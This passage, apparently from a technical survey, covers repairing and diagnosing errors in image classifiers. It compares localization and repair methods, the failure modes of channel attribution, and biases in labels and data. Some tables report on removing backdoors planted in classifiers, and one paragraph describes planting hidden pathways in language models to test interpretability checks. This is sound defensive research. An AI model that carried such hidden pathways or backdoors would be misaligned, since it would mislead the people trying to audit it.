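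| Level | Methods | Relative change in accuracy | Errors corrected | New errors, as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 6 | +0.17% | 14.82% | 1.94% |
| Layer | 2 | −0.50% | 5.99% | 0.94% |
| Neuron | 8 | −1.01% | 7.32% | 1.72% |

Whole-model methods ranked first on both accuracy and errors corrected. Neuron-level methods corrected more errors than layer-level ones but lowered accuracy more. Only 11 of 63 combinations of method and dataset corrected more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy, and 10 of those used whole-model methods.

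The whole-model methods' lead is less certain than their averages suggest. The 63 combinations exclude five in which a method lowered accuracy by more than 10%, all involving whole-model methods. A developer who used one of these methods without testing it first would risk a similar drop. The layer-level results come from only two methods, one of which did not change accuracy at all on two datasets.

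The last two columns also have different denominators, so a reader can't subtract one from the other. The next table converts the rates for a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 into numbers of images. Of every 1,000 test images, the original network misclassified about 138.

| Neuron-level method | Errors corrected | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| I-REPAIR | 27.0 | 73.6 |
| INNER | 12.2 | 13.5 |
| NeuRecover | 9.5 | 13.7 |
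| Arachne | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| CARE | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| VERE | 0.7 | 0.6 |

I-REPAIR, which selects weights by their gradients and then retrains them, corrected the most errors but broke almost three times as many correct answers. Arachne broke as many as it corrected. VERE, which uses formal verification to guide its changes, corrected slightly more than it broke but changed almost nothing. On ordinary errors, these methods mostly replace old mistakes with new ones. That may be worthwhile if the old mistakes are more dangerous than the new ones, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit.

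The methods also worked less well on larger networks. Apricot corrected over 70% of a small digit network's errors but only 2.6% of the errors of a ResNet-18 trained on a variant of CIFAR-10. It reduced the accuracy of a DenseNet-121 trained on ImageNet by more than 10%. Arachne's correction rate fell from 12.7% on the digits to 0.34% on ImageNet. You et al. attribute this to the complexity of the networks. However, each larger network also had a different dataset, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of a harder task. Testing small and large networks on the same images would separate the two effects.

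Repair can also change properties that the accuracy figure leaves out:

- Robustness: On the digits, Apricot and another whole-model method, Editable Training, reduced the success of adversarial attacks by 70% and 80%. INNER raised it to 99.7%. HUDD, a whole-model method that was among the best for accuracy, made networks easier to attack on every dataset.
- Fairness: INNER reduced the difference in error rates between groups by 34% on photographs of faces, more than any other method. A layer-level method, 3M-DNN, increased it by 44%.
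- Previously correct answers: Methods that changed the network more tended to break more of them. Editable Training corrected 36.5% of errors but introduced new errors on 12.4% of images.

No method was among the best on every measure. Combining the predictions of the original and repaired networks can limit the side effects of repair. In a test on faces, this improved robustness, fairness and the share of originally correct answers that stayed correct, while accuracy stayed fairly high. However, it requires running both networks, and it doesn't explain why the repair did harm.

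### Does better localization lead to better repair?

The most direct test is to repeat a repair on randomly chosen units. The table shows how much the fault decreased when CARE and SHARPEN repaired the units they had selected, and when the same search repaired random ones.

| Method | Fault | Selected units | Random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHARPEN | Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| SHARPEN | Adversarial inputs, CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 0.5% |
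| SHARPEN | Racial unfairness, income data | 90.8% | 36.4% |
| CARE | Backdoor, traffic signs | 100.0% | 0.5% |
| CARE | Backdoor, digits | 98.7% | 9.4% |
| CARE | Backdoor, clothing | 99.7% | 9.4% |

For backdoors, both the choice of units and the way they are chosen clearly matter. When CARE repaired the units with the largest gradients, the three attacks' success fell by only 2%, 11% and 70%. When it searched all the weights for the same length of time, the average reduction was only 36%, probably because the larger search had not finished.

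The random controls are still weaker than they could be. Sun and colleagues don't state whether SHARPEN's random units came from the same layers as the selected ones. If the layers differed, part of SHARPEN's advantage may come from choosing more influential layers. In the tests of CARE, the random repairs used values of α that the researchers had chosen based on CARE's results.

Repairing randomly chosen units reduced unfairness by an average of 74%, compared with 62% for the units CARE selected. But accuracy fell by 11.8 points with the random units and only 1.5 with CARE's. Localization helped here by limiting the loss of accuracy, and a comparison that measured only unfairness would have favoured random selection.

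Arachne provides the only comparison of this kind on ordinary errors. In each of 30 runs, Sohn and colleagues gave it a random tenth of a network's errors to correct. They compared its usual method of selecting weights with choosing the weights that had the largest gradients and with choosing weights at random. The last column covers the whole test set, including errors that the repair didn't target.

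| Dataset | Weights chosen by | Targeted errors corrected | Correct answers broken | Net change in correct images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Arachne | 10.8% | 3.1% | −14.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient alone | 13.6% | 5.9% | −103.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random choice | 1.7% | 0.1% | +9.1 |
| Traffic signs | Arachne | 13.0% | 0.7% | +7.5 |
| Traffic signs | Gradient alone | 10.7% | 0.8% | −8.1 |
| Traffic signs | Random choice | 0.9% | 0.0% | +4.8 |

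Repairing the weights Arachne selected corrected far more of the targeted errors than repairing random weights. But on CIFAR-10, the random repair left more images correct overall because it changed so little. On traffic signs, the gain with Arachne's selection was larger than with random weights by less than three images out of 12,630. Localization found weights that influenced the errors, but most of those weights also influenced correct answers.

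To measure how accurately Arachne locates faulty weights, Sohn and colleagues altered one weight at a time until at least 0.1% of test predictions changed, then checked how high Arachne ranked it. In a clothing classifier, the altered weight ranked above 99.45% of the others on average, compared with 92.37% using gradients alone. But that network has about 79,400 weights, so about 440 still ranked above the altered one. Arachne repaired only about eight weights, so a repair could easily miss the one at fault.

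These experiments can't show whether more accurate localization leads to better repair. They didn't include repairs of the planted faults, and nobody knows the correct location of the ordinary errors that were repaired. BDefects4NN measured both localization accuracy and repair for backdoors and found that they generally improved together, although large drops in overlap with the true locations sometimes made little difference to the repair.

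Hase, Bansal and colleagues examined the same question for language models in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), and found that tracing where a model stores a fact did not help them choose which layer to edit to change that fact.

The success of a repair also depends on how the method changes the weights. When Sohn and colleagues used ordinary gradient training on only the weights that Arachne had selected, the networks' performance barely changed. They suggest that gradient training got stuck where differential evolution did not. A failed repair therefore doesn't prove that the localization was wrong. By contrast, replacing SHARPEN's evolution strategy with RACOS, another gradient-free search, made only a moderate difference. The average reduction in unfairness rose from 78.1% to 87.4%, and the loss of accuracy rose from 1.8% to 3.0%.

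## When does channel attribution give the wrong diagnosis?

A repair may fail because the search selected bad weights or because the diagnosis identified the wrong channels. The low overlap between diagnosed channels and planted backdoors suggests that wrong diagnoses are common. Some occur by chance among thousands of filters. Others have a specific mechanism that developers can often check for once they know about it.

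### Missing evidence

Suppose a channel that detects windows has a final-layer weight of 0.1 for "ski resort" and 1.5 for "house", a difference of −1.4. Its average activation on correctly classified houses is 1.0, so on average it lowers the margin of "ski resort" over "house" by 1.4. On one house its activation is 0, and the network predicts "ski resort". Gradient times activation gives the channel a contribution of −1.4 · 0 = 0. Ablation, integrated gradients and Shapley values also give it 0 if their baseline is zero, because setting the channel to zero changes nothing. The missing activation may be the whole reason for the error, but the channel will not rank near the top.

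The remedy is to measure the activation from its usual level instead of from zero:

contribution(k) = [w(wrong,k) − w(true,k)] · [a(k) − usual activation of k]

This gives −1.4 · (0 − 1.0) = +1.4, the amount by which the missing response raised the margin. The result depends on which images are used to compute the average. The channel might average only 0.1 over images of every class, since few of them show windows, and its contribution would then shrink to 0.14. Correctly classified images of the true class are the better baseline here.

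A contribution of +1.4 doesn't show why the channel was inactive. The windows may have been out of view, the filter may have missed them, or something else in the photograph may have suppressed the response. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues studied suppression in *What is Missing?* (2026). A filter can have positive weights for one pattern and negative weights for another. If windows add 2 to a channel's input and pine branches subtract 2.5, the sum is −0.5, and the ReLU turns it into 0. A photograph with neither also gives 0. To tell the two cases apart, the developer has to look at the separate inputs before the ReLU.

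To measure suppression, researchers took the 100 images that most strongly activated each channel in a network's last layer before the classifier. They pasted a small patch into a random corner of each image and recorded the channel's average activation.

| Patch | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| One that strongly activates the channel | 3.88 | 0.25 |
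| One that gives the channel its lowest values | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The suppressing patches lowered the activation by 68% in VGG19 and 83% in ResNet-50. Random patches lowered it by only about a tenth, so damage to the image explains little of the effect. The researchers chose the suppressing patches for their extreme effect, so the experiment shows that patterns can suppress channels strongly, but not how often this causes an error. They also noticed that channels important for one class often respond negatively to patterns from a similar class. For example, one channel that supports "Border Collie" responds negatively to patterns from Leonbergers, another dog breed. Suppression may therefore be worth checking when a network confuses two similar breeds.

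Standard attribution can reveal a suppressing pattern only if the pattern is present in the image. Hesse and colleagues recommend two additional checks. The first finds what suppresses a channel by looking for patches that give it the lowest values before the ReLU. The second finds what suppresses a class by computing attributions for that class's score on images of other classes, where the suppressing patterns are more likely to appear, and looking for negative contributions. Negative contributions can also be noise, so it is safer to use both checks together.

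An experiment with photographs of skin lesions shows why this matters. In the training set, a coloured patch appeared with every benign lesion and no malignant one. A common correction penalizes the network during training if the patch contributes to the "benign" score. The experiment compared this correction with a version that also penalizes the patch's effect on the "malignant" score. The table gives the accuracy on new photographs, in percent.

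| Training | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4 | 99 | 0 |
| Penalty on the "benign" score | 66 | 88 | 17 |
| Penalty on both scores | 74 | 88 | 43 |

The uncorrected network labelled almost every benign lesion without a patch as malignant. A heat map can't highlight the cause in those photographs, because the cause is the absence of a patch. Attribution with the average baseline would flag the channel that detects the patch, although that channel is working correctly.

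Penalizing both scores raised average accuracy on photographs without patches to 81%, the same as for a network trained without the bias. But the network continued to rely on the patch, although the researchers conclude that their method removes the bias. Adding a patch to malignant lesions still lowered accuracy from 88% to 43%.

### Redundancy

Suppose the wrong class's score is the maximum of two channels, A and B, and both are at 2. Removing either one leaves the score at 2, so ablating one channel at a time attributes no effect to either, although removing both lowers the score by 2. Shapley values avoid this mistake by averaging each channel's contribution over both orders in which the channels can be added. The channel added first contributes 2 and the other contributes 0, so each has a Shapley value of 1.

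Gradients don't solve the problem. If A were at 2.1 and B at 2, the gradient would be 1 for A and 0 for B, so gradient times activation would assign the whole score to A. But weakening A would barely change the score, because B would then determine it.

Shapley values don't show how the channels work together, however. They are the same if the score is the minimum of the two channels:

| Score | Removing A lowers it by | Removing B lowers it by | Removing both lowers it by | Shapley value of each |
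|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of A and B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Minimum of A and B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

With the minimum, changing either channel is enough. With the maximum, the developer has to change both. The difference shows up in a comparison of joint and separate removals:

interaction(A,B) = effect of removing both − effect of removing A − effect of removing B

The interaction is +2 for the maximum, which indicates that the channels can replace each other, and −2 for the minimum, which indicates they depend on each other. Testing every pair among 512 channels would take 130,816 forward passes per image, but testing only pairs among the 20 channels with the highest Shapley values would take 190. If three channels can replace each other, removing any two still has no effect, so the developer needs to search for a larger group.

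It is less clear how common redundancy is among channels. Bau and colleagues' scene classifier could still partly recognize ski resorts after they removed the four channels most important for that class, and its accuracy on the class fell close to chance only after they removed 20. Redundancy could explain this, but the other 16 channels may each have added evidence of their own. Fong and colleagues' channel masks have a related limit, because finding one group of channels that is sufficient doesn't show that the network needs that group. In their illustrated example, 25 of 528 channels were enough to preserve the class score, but a different 25 might have done equally well.

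### Channels with mixed roles

An attribution vector gives each channel one number, even if the channel responds to several unrelated things. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) found a channel near the end of a ResNet-50 that responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. If this channel ranked high for an error, its score wouldn't show which of the two patterns had activated it. Switching the channel off to correct an error involving clocks would also remove evidence for cauliflowers.

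Ablation alone can't identify channels that have several roles. Removing a waterfall channel also lowered accuracy on fountains and hot springs, but probably because the channel had a single role in detecting moving water, which all three classes contain.

To separate the two cases, Hesse and colleagues take a channel that matters to two classes and compute how much each channel in the previous layer contributed to its activation. They average these contributions over the images of each class and compare the two sets of averages by cosine similarity. If the channel detects the same thing in both classes, it should receive its input from the same earlier channels. They treat a similarity below 0.5 as a sign of mixed roles. The clock and cauliflower channel scored 0.47, just below the threshold, so the number of mixed channels the test finds depends on where the threshold is set.

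They then split the channel into three copies. One copy leaves out the inputs that serve mainly cauliflowers, another leaves out those that serve mainly clocks, and the third keeps only the inputs that belong to neither pattern in particular. Before any ReLU,

original channel = clock copy + cauliflower copy − shared copy

Suppose that on one image the clock inputs add 3, the cauliflower inputs add 0 and the shared inputs add 1, so the original channel's value is 4. The clock copy's value is 4, the cauliflower copy's is 1 and the shared copy's is 1. Adding the first two and subtracting the shared copy gives 4 + 1 − 1 = 4, the original value, so the network's output stays the same, but the developer can score or change each role separately.

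Across all the mixed channels found in that layer, each new copy averaged 114% or 125% of the original activation on images of its own class. On images of the other class, the averages were between −9% and −21%. This separates the two classes well, but the method needs class labels, handles two roles at a time, and may work less well in early layers, where channels are less related to classes.

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) splits units without labels. The method finds the image positions where a unit is most active and lists what each unit in the previous layer contributed at each position. It groups similar lists and creates one subunit per group. It then divides every incoming weight among the subunits so that the shares add up to the original weight, which again leaves the network's output unchanged.

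Other researchers use directions or sparse autoencoder features as units instead of channels. A direction is a fixed combination of channels, such as 0.8 of one and 0.6 of another. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once, and uses them to approximately rebuild the layer's activations. Bağcı and colleagues compared these alternatives on DINOv2, a vision transformer. In the table, coherence measures the similarity among the images that most activate a unit.

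| Unit | Coherence | ImageNet accuracy | Variation in activations reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 84.3% | 100% |
| Directions from principal component analysis | 33.0 | 81.8% | 84.2% |
| Features from an archetypal sparse autoencoder | 51.6 | 81.3% | 84.8% |
| Features from a matching pursuit sparse autoencoder | 56.9 | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| DUNE's subunits | 64.9 | 84.3% | 100% |

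The loss of accuracy matters more for diagnosing errors than for describing a network, because a developer might diagnose mistakes that the approximation created. A fall from 84.3% to 82.9% adds a net 14 errors per 1,000 images. Splitting the original units avoids this problem. Directions were also less coherent than the original units in this test, although they did better on two other measures, so they are not necessarily easier to interpret.

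DUNE also gave more consistent results across repeated runs on the same data (91.7% average similarity) than the archetypal autoencoder (86.9%), which was designed for stability. But DUNE's splitting works only on linear layers and 1-by-1 convolutions, not on the 3-by-3 filters of VGG-16. Neither *DUNE* nor the study of clocks and cauliflowers diagnoses misclassifications in its main experiments, so it isn't yet known whether separated units lead to better diagnoses.

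Channel attribution can also miss a pattern that is spread over many channels. Suppose snow activates ten channels to 0.5 each, and each has a weight difference of 0.3 towards "ski resort". Each channel adds 0.15 to the margin, which looks negligible, but together they add 1.5. A direction that weights all ten channels equally captures the whole 1.5 in one score. To find such a direction, a developer can train a linear classifier to separate the activations for images with and without snow, then take the direction perpendicular to its boundary. This works only for patterns the developer already suspects and can collect examples of.

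### Unnatural activations

Setting a channel to zero can produce activations in later layers that never occurred in training. Suppose that channels A and B always have the same activation on real images, and that a later channel computes ReLU(B − A − 0.5), which is therefore always zero on those images. If A and B are both at 2 and a developer sets A to zero, the later channel rises to 1.5. If that channel raises the score of the true class, the change may correct the error. The developer would then conclude that A had caused the error, even though the correction came through a connection that has no effect on real images.

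Replacing a channel's value with one from another real image instead of zero helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with a simple case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural values of two channels fill a circle of radius r. Measured from the centre, the points (r, 0) and (0, r) lie on the edge. Taking the first value from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and outside the circle. They extend the proof to every shape except a box whose sides line up with the channels, where any value of one channel can occur with any value of the other.

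An unnatural state is harmless if the difference doesn't affect the later layers. Grant and colleagues also stress that the harm depends on what the researcher claims. A developer who plans to prune channel A can trust the ablation, because the pruned network will always run without A. But the ablation doesn't support the claim that A caused the original error.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can detect such misleading successes. They planted hidden pathways in four language models. These pathways stay inactive on all the ordinary test sentences but can switch on when a researcher changes the model's activations. Liu and Chen then turned the pathways off to identify which successful interventions had depended on them.

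Measuring how far the changed activations lie from natural ones worked poorly as a check for misleading successes. A check's score is how often it rates a randomly chosen misleading success as more suspicious than a genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. Two common distance measures did worse than guessing on sentences that require "he" or "she", scoring between 0.21 and 0.46. They did not exceed 0.62 on any task.

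A better check looks at the layers after the intervention. It records the range in which each later unit stays on ordinary inputs that lead to the same answer, repeats the intervention with the later units held within those ranges, and measures how much of the effect disappears:

unnatural share = (margin after the intervention − margin with later units held in range) / typical margin on ordinary inputs

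Here the margin is the new answer's lead over the old one. If the margin is 3 after the intervention and −1 when the later units are held in range, and a typical margin is 4, the share is (3 + 1)/4 = 1. In the example with channels A and B, the later channel's natural range is zero. Holding it at zero would remove the correction and show that the diagnosis was false.

This check scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual units out of their usual ranges. It scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models when every unit stayed within its usual range and only the combination was unnatural. Also comparing combinations of activations with natural ones raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 in some cases but left it close to chance in others.

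The problem may be rare in networks without planted pathways. In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their usual ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one grammar task, but only when the researchers barred the intervention from using the directions that normally carry the information. The experiments didn't include image classifiers, but the check should be easy to adapt because a developer can record each later channel's range on correctly classified images.

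### Unstable scores

Two attribution methods can score the same channels differently for the same image, as Jung and Oh showed in a comparison with Shapley values. This happens especially when the layers above the channel are nonlinear.

A more serious failure is a score that hardly depends on the network. Fong and colleagues cite studies in which some methods based on backpropagation produced the same heat map whichever class they explained, and in some cases even after the network's weights were changed. Such a map can't explain a particular mistake, though it may look convincing because it outlines the object. When Fong and colleagues tested their own image masks by replacing the weights of VGG-16 with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, the masks changed clearly.

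A developer can apply the same test to channel scores by randomizing the weights after the chosen layer and recomputing the ranking. If the top channels stay the same, the ranking doesn't reflect what the network learned to do with them.

Even a sound method will show some agreement, because a very active channel can have a large contribution with almost any weight. If one channel is ten times as active as another and the weight differences are random numbers between −1 and 1, the more active channel will have the larger contribution in absolute value 95% of the time. Comparing signed contributions is therefore better, because random weights should scramble the signs. A second test is to change the target to a different pair of classes, which should also change the ranking.

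Comparing several methods also helps, but agreement between them doesn't prove that they are right. All the methods with a zero baseline give the silent window channel a contribution of zero. Agreement is evidence that the baseline is harmless only if the methods use different baselines, not just different formulas.

### Faults outside the feature channels

A ranking of channels always has a top, even if the fault lies in the final layer, the labels or the training data.

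*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* tries to separate faults in the feature layers from faults in the final layer. The network is a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into ten classes, such as trucks, ships and frogs. It misclassified 163 of 5,000 test images. The researchers used CLIP to judge these errors. CLIP places images and captions in a common space, so it can classify a photograph by finding the closest caption.

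Researchers trained a linear map from the ResNet's 512 features into CLIP's space. For each misclassified image, they mapped the ResNet's features and used CLIP to classify the result. If CLIP's prediction was correct, the features apparently contained enough information, so the researchers attributed the error to the final layer. Otherwise, they attributed it to the feature layers. They also counted an error against the feature layers when both parts might be at fault.

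This procedure assigned 61 errors to the feature layers and 84 to the final layer. The other 18 stayed unassigned because CLIP misclassified the original photographs too. If all 18 belonged to the feature layers, the split would be almost even, at 79 to 84.

There are stronger reasons to doubt the division. The researchers tested it by damaging known parts of the network and counting where the method placed the resulting errors:

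| Damaged part | Errors assigned to the feature layers | Errors assigned to the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Two neurons in every convolutional layer | 4,271 | 405 |
| Final layer | 101 | 4,571 |
| One group of convolutional layers (residual block 3) | 1,183 | 3,064 |

The first two results are right, but in the last row the method assigned 72% of the errors to the final layer, although the damage was in the feature layers. Many of the 84 errors may therefore have begun in earlier layers. The damaged features may still have held enough information for the map and CLIP to recover the class, even though the ResNet's own final layer couldn't use it. If so, an error "in the final layer" only means that a different classifier could have classified the image correctly from the same features.

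The map can also cause the opposite mistake. It reproduces about 79% of the variation in CLIP's image representations, so it may distort good features and lead the method to wrongly attribute an error to the feature layers. The study also covers only one network and one dataset. The network had learned its features from all of ImageNet, and the researchers trained only its final layer on the ten classes. A network trained end to end on its own task might have a different balance of errors.

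A more direct test, which doesn't use CLIP, is to keep the feature layers fixed, retrain only the final layer on a balanced set of images, and count how many errors disappear on new images. Those errors could be fixed without changing any filter. The remaining errors may come from the filters, but retraining can also fail for other reasons.

Wrong labels mislead attribution more directly because they reverse the meaning of the margin. Levin and colleagues' network classified the photograph labeled "passenger car" as a "locomotive." If the photograph does show a locomotive, the channels with the largest positive contributions are the ones that detected it, and weakening them would make the network worse.

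A few wrong labels can strongly influence a group diagnosis. The loss gradient is roughly proportional to 1 − p(true), so an image whose wrong label gets a probability of 1% counts about 1.65 times as much as a close call whose correct label gets 40%. It is therefore sensible to check the labels by hand before computing any attributions, starting with the errors on which the network is most confident.

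Missing training data can mislead a developer even when every label is correct. *Camera Bias in a Fine Grained Classification Task* describes networks trained to tell two manufacturers' shampoo bottles apart by tiny differences in the printed batch code. In one training set, all the photographs of the first manufacturer's bottles came from iPhone and Samsung cameras, and all those of the second came from Huawei and Redmi cameras. The test set had equal numbers of photographs of each manufacturer's bottles from every camera.

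| Training photographs | ResNet-34 accuracy on the test set |
|---|---|
| All five cameras, both manufacturers with each | 97.4% |
| Two cameras, both manufacturers with each | 95.7% |
| Four cameras, a different pair for each manufacturer | 50.5% |

Because the training photographs for each manufacturer came from a different pair of cameras, the network had learned to recognize the camera. It gave the first manufacturer's label to every test photograph from an iPhone or Samsung, and the second's to nearly every one from a Huawei or Redmi. It correctly classified 54% of the photographs from a fifth camera that wasn't used in training.

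Attribution would probably rank the channels that detect the camera at the top, which would correctly describe how the network reached its answers. But suppressing those channels wouldn't make the network use the batch codes unless it had also learned something about them. The training set lacked photographs of both manufacturers' bottles from the same camera. The second row of the table shows that two cameras were enough, even though the test set included three others.

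The researchers found a sign of the problem without examining any channels, by computing the small pixel changes that would most easily reverse a network's answer. In the network trained on all the combinations, these changes were concentrated around the batch code and other visible parts of the bottle. In the network that recognized cameras, they formed coloured bands across blank areas of the picture, which contain no information about the manufacturer. A simpler check is to count the errors separately for each combination of camera and label, but this requires test photographs of the combinations missing from the training set.
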